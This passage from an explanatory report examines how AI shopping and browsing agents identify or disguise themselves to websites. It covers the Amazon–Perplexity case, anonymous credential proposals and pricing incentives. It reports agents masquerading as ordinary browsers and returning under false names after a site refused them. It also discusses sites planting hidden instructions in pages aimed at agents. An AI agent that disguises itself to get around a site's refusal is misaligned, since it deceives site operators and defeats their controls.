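Because only the user's computer contacts Amazon, the judges concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers and that the Assistant is her tool. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) notes that the judges also worried about exposing ordinary users of agents to criminal liability.

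The ruling supports Perplexity's argument that the agent and its user are one visitor, but it doesn't establish a right for agents to browse without identifying themselves. The judges limited it to the meaning of "access" and to the facts before them. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that claims for breach of contract or other wrongs remain open, and that courts might treat a more autonomous agent differently. An agent running in its operator's data centre contacts the shop from the operator's machines, so the court's reasoning may not protect it.

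The ruling also puts users in an awkward position, because a footnote leaves Amazon free to control access through its terms of service, which its customers have accepted. Commenting on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks what legal position Perplexity's users are in if they are the ones accessing Amazon. Amazon may be reluctant to sue its customers, but it could close their accounts.

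On August 18, Amazon asked the full appeals court to reconsider, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused three weeks later. On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. It accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If those servers do more than the judges believed, the court's August reasoning could lose its factual basis. No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

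### Shutting out rivals' agents

Perplexity has also accused Amazon of trying to stifle competing AI companies (Law360, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, 2026). Amazon's own shopping assistant, Rufus, keeps customers in Amazon's shop, but they may buy elsewhere if they use another company's agent.

EFF argues that companies have used anti-hacking claims for decades to shut down comparison shopping. Southwest Airlines, Ryanair and Craigslist have all brought such claims in disputes over the collection of their listings. These companies worry about agents for the same reason, since an agent can check many shops at once. The appeals court found that barring Comet's agent would reduce consumer choice.

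Amazon sells a cloud browser for agents, with optional signatures that help them past other sites' defences, so its objection to agents in its own shop looks at least partly commercial. It may also have a real security concern, since software that handles customers' logins deserves some scrutiny. Once an agent identifies itself, Amazon can block it for either reason. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* promotes signatures as a way for publishers to decide which bots they welcome, and publishers can use them to refuse a competitor's bot as easily as a scraper.

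### Costs to sites and to other visitors

Sites lose the benefits of accountability when agents look like ordinary browsers, and they may also have to handle more traffic. On December 6, 2025, Jerome Segura of the security company DataDome asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to fetch one web page. PPC Land reports that the site received 16 requests from 12 addresses, which belonged to hosting companies, home internet providers and mobile networks. None of the requests named xAI or Grok.

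Some of the requests carried the user-agent strings of Chrome on a Mac or Safari on an iPhone. Seven arrived within a single second under the default name of a programming tool, which showed that a program had sent them but not whose program it was. This was one test of one page a year ago, and xAI may since have changed how Grok fetches pages.

If the suitcase shop received 16 requests for every question, 1,000 people asking Grok about suitcases could generate 16,000 requests, unless Grok reused stored copies. A large retailer would barely notice, but a small shop might pay for extra capacity. The shop wouldn't know which company to contact about the traffic, and it couldn't easily limit the requests by address.

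PPC Land attributes such behaviour to blocking, because an operator can't rely on one polite request that a site may refuse. But it also warns that disguise leads sites to resist more. A shop that can't tell agents from people may make every unrecognised visitor log in or solve a CAPTCHA before seeing a price. Customers would then lose time and privacy because of the agents' disguise. People who share IP addresses with many others would probably suffer first, as Tor users already do.

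*Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a file in which each site states what agents may do there. Agents willing to follow the rules could identify themselves to a site by complying, and the site could aim its defences at the rest. The paper concedes that some sites won't want this arrangement. Agent operators have little reason to follow the file at a shop that bans agents entirely.

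### Keeping quiet and posing as a person

An agent can decline to announce itself without telling the site anything false. Much of the disagreement about deception comes from equating this with posing as a person.

RFC 9110, the HTTP standard, does not require an automated client to disclose that it is automated. Clients should normally send a user-agent string, but a user may configure one not to. The standard discourages software makers from using another product's name to claim compatibility, but does not prohibit it.

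Browser makers have stretched even this mild advice. Chrome's own string begins with "Mozilla" and also mentions Safari, because older sites sent their best pages only to browsers with familiar names. At the suitcase shop, an agent's conduct could range from silence to an outright lie:

| What the agent does | What the shop learns | How to describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Works inside the user's own Chrome, which sends its usual string | The true name of the browser, and nothing about the agent | Silence |
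| Sends no user-agent string | Nothing about the software | Silence, though an unusual one |
| Runs as a separate program but gives Chrome's name | A false name for the software | Masquerading, which the HTTP standard discourages |
| Returns under a different name after the shop refuses it | A false name, given to get around a refusal | Imitation |
| Tells the shop that it is a person | A false answer to a direct question | Imitation |

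A person who sends a friend to buy a suitcase doesn't have to tell the shop, and the friend isn't lying by walking in. But if the shop asks whether the friend is buying for someone else, a false answer is a lie. The same distinction works fairly well for agents. If an agent doesn't identify itself, the website can still ask and set conditions, but it loses that choice if the agent disguises itself after being refused.

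Comet falls somewhere between silence and imitation. It is a real browser built on the same open-source code as Chrome, so a Chrome-like user-agent string describes the software largely accurately. But Perplexity declined to make Comet's Assistant identifiable after Amazon had objected to it, and Amazon can reasonably call that more than silence. In 2025, Cloudflare alleged that Perplexity sent disguised requests to sites that had refused its declared ones. That would be clear imitation, but Perplexity disputes that most of the disguised requests were its own.

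### How well blending in protects against altered content

Blending in defeats any rule that looks for a name or a signature, and such rules are the cheapest to write. It does much less against a shop that studies fingerprints. Suppose the suitcase shop wants to charge agents $230 instead of $200:

| What the shop uses to find agents | Declared agent | Undeclared agent in a data centre | Undeclared agent in the user's browser |
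|---|---|---|---|
| Names and signatures | $230 | $200 | $200 |
| Names, signatures and distinctive machines | $230 | $230 if its machine stands out | $200 in most cases |
| All of these and behaviour | $230 | $230 if its machine stands out | $200 at first, with a risk of altered pages later |
| Nothing, because it raises the price for everyone | $230 | $230 | $230 |

Amazon noticed Muse even though, by Amazon's account, Muse didn't identify itself. A site that can recognise and block an agent might also send it a false price, but mistakes in blocking often cost the site less. If showing a person a popup by mistake costs a shop $2 in annoyance and blocking an agent is worth $2, the shop needs a precision of only 50%. The suitcase shop needs 96.2% for its false price, because each person who sees $230 costs it $50. A shop may therefore detect agents accurately enough to block them but not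 to risk overcharging them.

Browsing as an ordinary browser can also expose an agent to altered content. Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, for example, may send decoy pages to an undeclared agent that looks suspicious, but it spares verified crawlers. Nor does blending in help if the agent's operator answers from a stored copy of a page that a declared fetcher collected earlier. If the agent logs in to a user's account, a shop can adjust prices for that user without knowing that an agent is involved.

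An agent that browses as an ordinary browser is protected because it resembles human visitors, whom the shop can't risk overcharging. The protection therefore depends on how many other agents browse the same way. In the earlier example of 100,000 visits, all 5,000 agents were undeclared, and the shop made $4,750 by overcharging 4,750 of them and 95 people.

Now suppose that 4,000 of the agents declare themselves. The detector catches 950 of the remaining 1,000 and still misclassifies 95 people. Its precision among undeclared visitors falls from 98.0% to 90.9%, and using it on them would lose the shop $2,850. The shop does better by overcharging only the 4,000 declared agents, which earns it $8,000. In this example, the undeclared agents avoid being overcharged only because most of the others have declared themselves.

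## Credentials that show an agent is approved without naming its operator

An anonymous credential is a cryptographic token that proves its holder belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. An agent could use one to show an online shop that someone has vetted it, without naming its operator. This would give the shop some of the accountability that a signature provides, while preserving some of the protection the agent would get from not identifying itself as an agent.

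Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a way for bots to show they are approved without naming their operators. They want to stop sites from singling out bots that act in the public interest. For example, a government site might block bots that track police activity, and a housing site might block bots that look for discrimination. They published the draft in July 2026 to start a discussion, and they warn that it hasn't yet had much security analysis.

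### From registration to the page

The agent's software is the client. An anchor vets clients and vouches for them. A moderator controls access to the shop's site, and the shop can run the moderator itself or leave the job to an intermediary. If agent.example used the system, it would work like this:

1. Agent.example registers with an anchor. The anchor checks that the operator meets its policy, for example that it is a registered company, controls a domain or has paid a $100 fee.
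2. The anchor gives the agent an endorsement, a small file with the anchor's signature. The agent can use the same endorsement at any number of sites.
3. On its first visit to the suitcase shop, the agent sends the moderator a zero-knowledge proof that it has a valid endorsement from an anchor the shop accepts.
4. The moderator checks the proof and issues a credential with a usage limit, say 1,000 requests a week. The credential works only with this moderator.
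5. The agent presents the credential when it requests the suitcase page. The moderator confirms that the agent is within its limit, and the shop sends the page.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The agent uses one to prove that it has an endorsement with a valid signature from the anchor. If it sent a copy of the endorsement instead, every shop would see the same file and could recognise the agent by it. The moderator can check the proof but can't reconstruct the endorsement from it, and two proofs from the same endorsement look unrelated. Even if the anchor and the moderator compare their records, they can't match the proof to a registration.

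The agent could do without a credential by repeating this proof with every request, but such general-purpose proofs take a lot of computing and bandwidth. Rescorla and Barnes therefore have the agent make one proof per shop and use a less demanding method afterwards.

The moderator sets the usage limit and can make it higher for clients of an anchor that vets large crawlers than for clients of one that vets shopping agents. The moderator can't give agent.example its own limit, because it can't tell agent.example from other clients of the same anchor.

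### Stopping an agent from enrolling twice

An agent that had used up its 1,000 requests might try to prove its endorsement again and collect a second credential. To prevent this, the proof includes a nullifier, a code that stays the same whenever the same endorsement is the basis for enrolling with the same moderator in the same period. In simplified form, the agent calculates it like this:

```
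nullifier = hash(secret in the endorsement, "shop.example", "week 48")
```

If agent.example tries to enrol twice in week 48, its second proof looks nothing like its first, but the nullifier is identical, so the moderator refuses the second enrolment. Another shop has a different domain, so the agent's nullifier is different there, and the two shops can't compare nullifiers to find a visitor they share. In week 49, the agent gets a new nullifier and can enrol again.

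This part of the design isn't finished. Rescorla and Barnes build on a set of protocols called MoLE, and they note that its nullifier doesn't appear to include the moderator's identity. If so, an endorsement would produce the same code everywhere, and the agent might be unable to use it at more than one site.

### Spending a balance that the shop can't see

Rescorla and Barnes suggest using Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) for the credential. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains the idea with a simplified version, in which a credential contains a random number and a balance. When the agent presents the credential, the moderator checks that the random number is new and that the balance is above zero. The moderator then issues a replacement with a new random number and a lower balance.

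If the moderator could read the balance, it could give one agent an unusual starting figure, such as 8,317, and recognise that agent when it returned with 8,316. ACT therefore hides the balance, and the agent proves only that it has enough left. To do this, the agent proves that it knows binary digits whose values add up to the hidden balance. For an agent with 12 credits, the digits are 1100, which stand for 8 plus 4. Binary digits can't add up to a negative number, so the agent can't overspend.

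The moderator can also adjust the balance based on what the agent does. If a request looks like an attempt to test a stolen card, the moderator can deduct a large amount or refuse to issue a replacement. The agent then loses access until it can enrol again, and the moderator still doesn't know whose agent it was.

In Cloudflare's tests, a server took about 1.8 milliseconds to process one ACT presentation, compared with 0.04 milliseconds for a simple single-use token. A shop that received 1,000 ACT presentations a second would need nearly two processor cores just to process them. The agent also has to wait for a replacement credential before making its next request. A related scheme, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), lets an agent make several requests at once, but nobody can cancel an ARC credential before the agent has used up its limit.

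### What the shop learns and what it gives up

The system compares with a signed request as follows:

| What the shop wants to do | Signed request | Anonymous Bot Authentication |
|---|---|---|
| Learn who runs the agent | It learns the operator's domain | It learns only that an accepted anchor vetted the client |
| Recognise the agent on its next visit | Yes | No |
| Limit the number of requests | Yes, for each operator | Yes, for each client, without knowing which client it is |
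| Admit or block one named operator | Yes | No |
| Check whether one operator obeys robots.txt | Yes | No |
| Send different pages to agents and people | Yes | Yes, if the anchor vouches only for agents |

The table assumes that the shop has no clue except the signature or the credential.

Rescorla and Barnes deliberately left out lists of permitted or forbidden bots, because such lists would also let a site discriminate against a single bot. Some sites have a legitimate use for them. The BBC, for example, wanted to cut off a customer's bots when the customer's contract ended, but under this design it couldn't block them by name. It could require a credential from an anchor that vouches only for current licensees, but it would then depend on that anchor to stop endorsing the former customer. Using a separate anchor for each licensee would let the BBC choose which licensees to admit, but only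 by removing their anonymity.

Shops would also no longer be able to track how each bot behaves over time. They would have to rely on the anchor to judge bots and decide whether the anchor does this well enough to trust.

### Overcharging one operator's users or all agents

The suitcase shop's earlier rule checked for the domain agent.example. With an anonymous credential the shop doesn't have that name, but it may know which anchor vouched for the visitor:

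```
if anchor == "bot-anchor.example":
    price = 230
else:
    price = 200
```

Rescorla and Barnes list "Providing separate content to bots vs. humans" among the uses their system supports. They say this use depends on whether the anchor also vouches for people and whether the agent hides which anchor it used. If bot-anchor.example vouches only for bots, nearly every visitor that triggers the rule is an agent, so the rule's precision is well above the 96.2% the shop needs. The credential therefore gives no more protection than a signature against a shop that overcharges all agents.

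Such a credential makes selective overcharging harder. The shop can't quote $230 to agent.example's users and $200 to everyone else's, so it has to overcharge all of the anchor's clients or none. Those clients may include an auditor, such as a consumer group. The auditor can't sign requests as agent.example, but it could register with the same anchor and present a credential that looks just like agent.example's. It could then compare the price the shop quotes to approved agents with the price in an ordinary browser. This partly answers Daniel Gillmor's objection about the Consumer Reports bot, which would no longer have to give its name.

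### When one operator dominates an anchor

The protection depends on the anonymity set, which is all the clients that a site can't tell apart from the one presenting a credential. The size of this set can be a misleading measure of how well it hides its members.

Suppose an anchor vouches for 50 operators. If each makes the same number of requests to the shop, a guess about who sent a particular request is right 2% of the time. But if agent.example makes 90% of the requests, the shop can guess "agent.example" every time and be right 90% of the time, even though the anchor still vouches for 50 operators and the cryptography works perfectly.

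A publisher in a licensing dispute with agent.example could exploit this by sending poor summaries to every agent with a credential from that anchor. Of every 100 summaries, 90 would reach agent.example's agents. By the earlier formula for altered pages, the publisher benefits if its loss from misleading another operator's agent is less than nine times its gain from misleading one of agent.example's. With 50 equal operators, it would benefit only if the loss were less than a forty-ninth of the gain.

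Such an imbalance is quite likely, since Southern reported that two companies' agents made most of the agent requests one security firm saw in a month. Hiding which anchor an agent used would make its operator harder to guess. If the moderator accepted four more anchors, each with as much traffic as the first, and agent.example used only the first, then guessing "agent.example" without knowing the anchor would be right only 18% of the time.

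### Private Access Control Tokens

Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) apply the same approach to people's browsers. Cloudflare announced the project on June 22, 2026, with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A browser would use an anonymous token from another site to prove that a person is involved. The companies want this to spare visitors CAPTCHAs and forced logins.

Mozilla's *PACT* argues that sites don't need to know who a visitor is if they can limit how much each visitor does. A limit works only if it applies to something scarce, such as a phone number or a paid subscription, because an attacker who can create new identities freely gets a new limit with each one. A VPN company could endorse its subscribers, and a subscriber's browser could exchange that endorsement for a credential to use at an online shop. The shop could then limit each subscriber separately instead of blocking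 the VPN's shared addresses.

Mozilla prefers PACT to systems in which device makers certify their customers' hardware and software. Apple has used one such system, Private Access Tokens, since 2022, and Google abandoned its proposal for another, Web Environment Integrity, in 2023. Mozilla objects that sites could use certification to shut out people with unapproved devices or browsers. Under PACT, any site that knows something scarce about its users could act as an anchor.

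PACT's technical design for the IETF is MoLE, the set of protocols that Rescorla and Barnes also use. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) requires the client to hide its anchor among all those the moderator accepts, which is optional in the bot proposal. People need this protection more than bots do. If a shop learned that a customer's endorsement came from a particular newspaper, it would know she had a relationship with that newspaper, and a list of all her anchors might identify her.

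When the anchor is hidden, a moderator can't tell which one vouched for a visitor, so it has to give every visitor the same starting limit. Mozilla expects moderators to set that limit low enough for the weakest anchor they accept, and to raise it for visitors who behave well.

### Whose credential an agent carries

Schlesinger and colleagues describe two ways to fit agents into this system. An agent that works in or alongside a person's browser can present that person's credential. The shop can't tell from the credential whether the agent or its user is visiting. If the agent misbehaves, the user loses access. Agents could instead get credentials through a separate pool of anchors, so sites can distinguish them from people. Mozilla also suggests that an operator could run its own anchor and vouch for its own agents.

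The choice among these largely determines whether the shop can use the credential to overcharge agents:

| Whose endorsement the agent uses | What the credential tells the shop | Can the shop overcharge agents by credential? |
|---|---|---|
| Its user's | The visitor is an approved person or that person's agent | Not without also overcharging people |
| One from an anchor for agents | The visitor is an approved agent | Yes, all agents that use such anchors |
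| One from its operator's own anchor | The visitor is one of this operator's agents, if the shop accepts no other anchor | Yes, this operator's agents alone |

Cloudflare's 2025 work on anonymous rate limits addresses a different problem, abusive users of a shared agent. Cloudflare suggests that an agent platform identify itself with Web Bot Auth and give each of its users a limited supply of anonymous tokens, for example 100 an hour. It built a small demonstration in which an agent receives three credits and uses one each time it requests a pizzeria's menu.

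With a revocable credential for each user, as in Cloudflare's scheme, the suitcase shop could cut off the card tester at agent.example and go on serving the other 1,999 customers without learning who any of them were. The method would also work for guests at the checkout, because the shop wouldn't need an account name from its own login page. But the shop would still know that the customers all came from agent.example, and could charge them $230. Rescorla and Barnes's scheme protects the operator's identity instead of the user's.

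### When people and agents share an anchor

Suppose the shop accepts an anchor that endorses people, some of whom send agents with their credentials. Of every 1,000 visits with this anchor's credentials, 300 come from agents and 700 from people. If the shop treats the credential as a sign of an agent, it will be right 30% of the time. The earlier figures for gains and losses give these results:

| | Quoting $230 | Hiding instructions in the page |
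|---|---|---|
| Gain from 300 agents, at $2 each | $600 | $600 |
| Loss from 700 people | $35,000, at $50 each | $700, at $1 each |
| Overall result | $34,400 loss | $100 loss |
| Precision needed | 96.2% | 33.3% |

With the shared anchor, it makes no sense for a website to overcharge visitors based on the credential alone. The anchor gives much less protection against hidden instructions that people wouldn't notice. Planting them would become profitable if agents made up 34% of visits.

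The shop can also combine the credential with a fingerprint. The earlier detector, which caught 95% of agents and mistook 1% of people for agents, lost the shop money when agents made 5% of visits. Among 1,000 visits with the shared credential, it correctly flags 285 agents and wrongly flags seven people, a precision of 97.6%. The shop makes $220.

The credential helps the shop spot agents here because they are unusually common among its holders. To prevent this, the mix of people and agents sharing an anchor has to roughly match the mix among the shop's visitors. An anchor that mostly attracts people who use agents would protect them poorly.

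### Drafts without a launch date

The bot proposal and PACT both appear to be some way from use. In December 2025, Trouton (2025) of Google brought PACT to an anti-fraud group at the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for browsers. Cloudflare hosted a workshop in London in May 2026. Schlesinger (2026) reports that participants prioritized reducing friction for users and counted AI agents in browsers as users' own software.

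When the companies announced the project in June, they gave no date for deployment, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*. The first MoLE drafts followed in July. One, *MoLE HTTP Transport* (2026), specifies the headers that a shop would use to request a credential and a client would use to present one.

The IETF has set up a mailing list for MoLE outside any working group. Its announcements for November 5 to 18, 2026, around the time of its autumn meeting, include a new group for another web protocol but none for MoLE. The architecture draft expires on January 7, 2027, unless it is renewed.

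Anonymous Bot Authentication expires on January 20. The IETF's bot authentication group scheduled 40 minutes for it at its July meeting, as much as for Meunier and Major's protocol (IETF, 2026). The group adopted that protocol in September, but Anonymous Bot Authentication still appears to be two individuals' proposal rather than the group's.

Privacy Pass, an older and simpler system standardized by the IETF, gives a browser single-use tokens after the browser passes a check such as a CAPTCHA. Cloudflare handles billions of these tokens a day, mainly for services that hide their users' addresses. But a site can't cancel tokens that a misbehaving visitor has already received, which is one of the problems ACT and MoLE are meant to solve.

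### Clues outside the credential

An anonymous credential hides the operator only if nothing else in the visit reveals it. If the request comes from an address on Google's published list for its agents, the site can identify the operator from that list. ChatGPT agent's unusual screen size and processor would also identify it. Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that sites can still use addresses and fingerprints, and Schlesinger and colleagues leave both problems to whoever deploys the system.

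To be fully anonymous, an operator would have to share IP addresses with others and use machines that look like theirs. A small operator on rented servers may already come close to doing this. A large company with its own address ranges would have to stop using them for these visits, and would lose the benefit of any reputation those addresses had with sites that don't accept credentials.

Timing can also link visits that the cryptography makes unlinkable. An agent that arrives at the shop without a credential has to enrol before it can present one. If the moderator sees a credential moments after an enrolment, it can guess that both came from the same client. It can even slow one visitor's enrolment so that the delay stands out. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that clients wait before using a new credential, but an agent can't wait long when someone has just asked it for a price.

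### Manipulating the list of accepted anchors

A client hides its anchor among those that the moderator accepts, so a dishonest moderator can identify it by changing the list. Suppose the moderator is a shop, there are eight anchors, A to H, and the client is an agent with an endorsement from C alone. The shop asks for a credential backed by A, B, C or D, and the agent provides one. The shop then asks for one backed by A or B, and the agent can't provide it. When the shop asks for one backed by C, the agent succeeds. These three requests identify one anchor out of eight, if the shop can tell that the answers all came from the same visitor.

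Rescorla and Barnes warn about this attack and a related one, in which a site that acts as its own anchor signs each client's endorsement with a different key. The client's proof then shows which key the site used, and therefore who the client is.

Both attacks require the site to tell different clients different things. Clients can check that everyone receives the same keys and list, for example through a public log or an independent copy. They can also limit how many requests for credentials they answer during a visit. These defenses don't help if the shop openly accepts a single anchor for agents, because every client then sees the same list and the shop can still infer that anyone who presents a credential is an agent. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that makers of client software could refuse to use credentials until enough clients share them.

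### Cheap registration and pooled limits

A usage limit is only as strong as the anchor's registration policy. Suppose registration costs $100 and each credential allows 1,000 requests a week. Scraping 100,000 pages a week then takes 100 registrations, which cost $10,000. If registration costs $1, they cost only $100. A high fee stops more scrapers, but it also keeps out students and hobbyists.

Clients can also pool their limits. Suppose two bots may each make 1,000 requests a week to the suitcase shop and 1,000 to a bookshop. If one uses only the suitcase shop and the other only the bookshop, they can swap their unused credentials and each make 2,000 requests a week to the site they use. Neither site can detect this from the credentials, because the requests look like they come from two approved clients within their limits.

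Some attacks also become harder to notice. A thief who tries stolen passwords on many accounts leaves a pattern across many requests, but the shop can't use anonymous credentials to connect them. It has to rely on network addresses and other clues, which work no better than before. Anyone who steals an anchor's private key can create unlimited endorsements, which exposes every moderator that accepts the anchor.

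### The power of anchors

A client becomes anonymous only after an anchor has approved it. An anchor can refuse an operator for any reason. If most sites accept the same few anchors, a refused operator is in the same position as one that Cloudflare won't verify today. Rescorla and Barnes expect that a company hosting many sites could run an anchor. The company couldn't tell approved clients apart when they visited those sites, but it could still refuse to register an operator.

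More anchors would give operators more choice, but each would have fewer clients, and agents might have to register again for many sites. Rescorla and Barnes therefore favour a small number of registration policies that many sites accept, perhaps with several competing anchors for each policy, much as different companies issue the certificates behind a browser's padlock. Mozilla proposes also giving sites combined statistics on how much abuse comes through each anchor, without revealing which anchor any individual uses. New anchors could then earn a reputation. Otherwise, sites might stick with the anchors they already know.

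*PACT the open web doesnt need another trust oligopoly* (2026) predicts that this won't be enough. It argues that people will farm tokens by collecting endorsements in bulk for abusive bots, and that anchors will respond by requiring certified hardware, the feature that made Web Environment Integrity unpopular. Cloudflare acknowledges a similar danger, since a system that can prove a visitor solved a CAPTCHA can also prove she has an Apple or Google account. Its test is whether anyone could build their own device and browser and still access the web, and it says work should stop if certified devices become the only workable signal.

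The critic's prediction is plausible because the endorsements that are easiest to get are also the easiest for attackers to collect in bulk. A shop under attack has good reason to drop the anchors that accept an email address and keep those that require a phone contract or a registered company. People and small operators who depended on the dropped anchors would then be unapproved again.

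## Declaring at some steps and not at others

An agent can read a shop's pages undeclared, then identify itself when it logs in, orders or pays. The shop learns whose agent it is dealing with before it takes payment, but can't use the declaration to alter the pages the agent relies on to choose what to buy. The shop can still hold the agent's service accountable for what happens at the declared steps. The card tester at agent.example did all the damage at the checkout, so a name given there would have been enough for the shop to suspend the service's payments.

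### How a shop asks for a signature

Meunier and Major propose in their introduction that bots sign every request, but their protocol leaves the decision to the client, so an agent can sign one request and not the next. A shop that wants a signature can ask for one with the Accept-Signature header, which the IETF defined in HTTP Message Signatures, the standard behind Web Bot Auth.

Suppose agent.example's agent reads the suitcase page unsigned, puts the suitcase in its basket and requests the checkout. The shop could reply like this:

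```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
Accept-Signature: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created;expires;nonce="q8Zt...";tag="web-bot-auth"
```

The header lists what the shop wants the signature to cover. To comply, the agent signs those parts of its next request, adds the two times, copies in the shop's nonce and asks for the checkout again. After that, it can keep signing or stop. It can also ignore the header, but then it probably won't get the checkout page.

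The shop can't send this reply to everyone, because ordinary browsers don't sign requests and a human customer would see an error. It has to guess which visitors are agents or give agents a separate checkout. An agent that intends to declare itself can avoid the problem by signing before the shop asks.

### Browsing and payment in Visa's protocol

Card networks already distinguish between agents that are browsing and agents that are buying. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) describes a system in which approved agents sign their requests to shops. Each signature applies to a particular shop, page and operation, either browsing or payment. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes further signatures for recognising the customer and for paying.

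The agent signals whether it is browsing or paying in the signature's tag, the field that normally contains `web-bot-auth`. The tag is `agent-browser-auth` for browsing and `agent-payer-auth` for paying, according to *Securing agentic commerce*, which Lohe and Allen wrote for Cloudflare, which worked on the protocol with Visa. Mastercard's Agent Pay also uses a tag to separate browsing from buying. Shops can use the tag to decide whether to deal with the agent.

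These tags distinguish two kinds of declared visit and don't provide for undeclared reading. Visa describes the agent as presenting a signature "with every interaction", but a shop can check a payment signature without having seen a browsing signature first. Cloudflare's *Accept agent traffic without getting scraped*, the guide to an experimental toolkit for merchants, lets each shop decide how to treat unsigned requests. It suggests requiring signatures at the checkout on the third day and enforcing the browsing tag on product pages in the second week. An agent might be able to read undeclared for only a few days at a shop that followed this plan.

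Agents that use Visa's payment service for agents must declare themselves at payment. Visa requires their providers to join the Trusted Agent Protocol and register, so that it can check their signatures before releasing payment details. An agent that types its user's card number into a normal checkout form doesn't go through this process.

### Google's partial signing

Google signs only some of Google-Agent's requests, which is different from choosing to declare at some steps and not at others. Google presents this as a gradual rollout, since websites have spent decades building systems around user-agent strings and IP addresses. Google doesn't specify in its guide which requests it signs, so a shop can't assume that a signed request comes from an agent that is ready to buy.

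An agent that sends unsigned requests is still declared, because a shop can recognise it by its name and published IP addresses. To read undeclared, an agent has to omit both its name and its signature and use IP addresses that its operator hasn't published. No large operator appears to have announced a policy of reading undeclared and then signing at the checkout.

### A $200 suitcase that costs $215 at the checkout

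Suppose agent.example's agent buys the suitcase in two stages:

1. At 15:00, it opens the suitcase page undeclared, reads a price of $200 and saves a copy.
2. It compares the reviews with those of other suitcases and decides to buy this one.
3. At 15:04, it signs its request for the checkout.
4. The checkout page lists the suitcase at $215.

The agent can see that the price has gone up by $15 since it made its choice. It can stop, tell its user and try another shop. It also read the reviews before declaring itself, so the shop couldn't have used the declaration to hide bad ones. If the agent had signed every request, a shop that charges declared agents $215 could have shown that price from the start, and the agent would have had nothing to compare it with.

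The earlier reading also helps the user set a sensible spending limit. Visa's service includes purchase instructions that the customer approves. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce* tells merchants with the most advanced kind of integration to test that they reject purchases outside a customer's instructions. A user who has seen the $200 price can approve $200 plus tax and delivery. If she hasn't seen it, she might approve anything up to $250 and never learn of the extra $15.

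The shop takes a risk by raising the price at this point. At the earlier cost of $150 per suitcase, it earns $50 on a sale at $200 and $65 on a sale at $215. Let *q* be the share of agents that notice the increase and leave. The higher price is more profitable only if:

65(1 − *q*) > 50

The shop loses money if more than about 23% of the agents leave. But it can infer from a payment tag that the agent has probably finished comparing, and some users will pay another $15 to avoid starting again.

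### What the agent can't prove

The extra $15 doesn't prove that the shop raised its price because the agent declared itself. It might be tax, since a 7.5% sales tax on $200 is exactly $15. In a sample order in Cloudflare's guide, tax alone raises the cost of a pair of headphones from $399.00 to $431.93. The agent therefore has to compare the price of the suitcase itself on both pages, not the total.

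Logging in can also change the price. Mastercard advises merchants to check that loyalty benefits and "personalized pricing" apply when an agent shops for a known customer. If the agent signs and logs in at the same moment, it can't tell which one changed the price.

It can narrow down the cause by changing one thing at a time and reloading the suitcase page after each change. The table shows what it would see if $15 came from a single source:

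| What the agent opens | Shop reacts to the signature | Shop reacts to the login | Shop adds tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitcase page, undeclared | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Suitcase page, signed | $215 | $200 | $200 |
| Suitcase page, signed and logged in | $215 | $215 | $200 |
| Total at the checkout | $215 | $215 | $215 |

A shop that reacts only to the payment tag would show $200 on all three suitcase pages and raise the item's price at checkout.

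A price increase when the agent signs may be a coincidence. A sale may have ended, or the shop may be testing prices at random. Suppose agents make 10,000 purchases, checking the price before and after they sign, and 100 of these purchases are at shops that always charge declared agents more. At the other shops, the price happens to rise between the two checks 3% of the time, which is 297 purchases. The agents then see 397 increases, and only about 25% of them result from the declaration.

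The agents can improve on this by taking the readings closer together. If they sign and reload within seconds, and only 0.3% of honest prices rise in that time, they see about 130 increases, and the declaration causes 77% of them. These rates are invented, but a single increase will rarely justify an accusation. For stronger evidence, the agents need repeated undeclared readings taken at the same moments as the signed ones.

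### How the shop connects the two stages

The shop can usually tell that the agent at the checkout is the visitor who read the suitcase page, because it normally uses a cookie to remember what is in the basket. When the agent sends that cookie with a signed request, the shop can link agent.example to every page that visitor opened earlier. The network address and the browser's fingerprint can also link the earlier page views to the checkout, though less reliably.

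A login also connects the agent's requests to a customer. If the customer consents, Visa's protocol can give the shop their email address, phone number, loyalty number or a reference to their card. The Accept-Signature header can also connect a signed request to an earlier unsigned one. If the shop gives each visitor a different nonce, the signed request will contain the nonce that the shop gave to the unsigned visitor.

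Declaring only after seeing a price does the agent little harm during the first purchase, and may even help. A shop that knows it has already shown this agent $200 has good reason not to ask for $215. But if the agent keeps its cookies, the shop can recognise it on later visits as soon as it opens a page. The shop can also study the earlier requests to learn what this operator's agents look like when they don't declare themselves, including which addresses they use.

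The agent could avoid this by deleting its cookies, changing its IP address and starting a new, signed visit to buy the suitcase. It would have to fill its basket again, which is easy for software. The shop would treat it as a new visitor and might show it $215 throughout, but the agent would still have its record of the $200 price. Separate visits are therefore better at revealing a dishonest shop, though connected visits may do more to discourage dishonesty. An agent that works in its user's browser can't easily separate its visits, because it shares the user's IP address and often her login.

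Once the agent has signed a request, it may not be able to go back to reading pages undeclared. Meunier and Major suggest that a busy site check one signature and then issue a session credential, which the client sends with later requests instead of signing each one. The shop would recognise the agent for as long as the agent sends that credential.

Another proposal, the IETF draft *AAuth-Headers* (April 2026), would let an agent identify itself gradually. A site can first ask for a signature that proves only that the agent holds a certain key, and ask for a verified identity later, so the operator's name could stay hidden until checkout. But the site could follow the key from page to page, and the first signature would reveal that the visitor was probably an agent, so the site could overcharge all agents at that point.

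### Shops that want a declaration first

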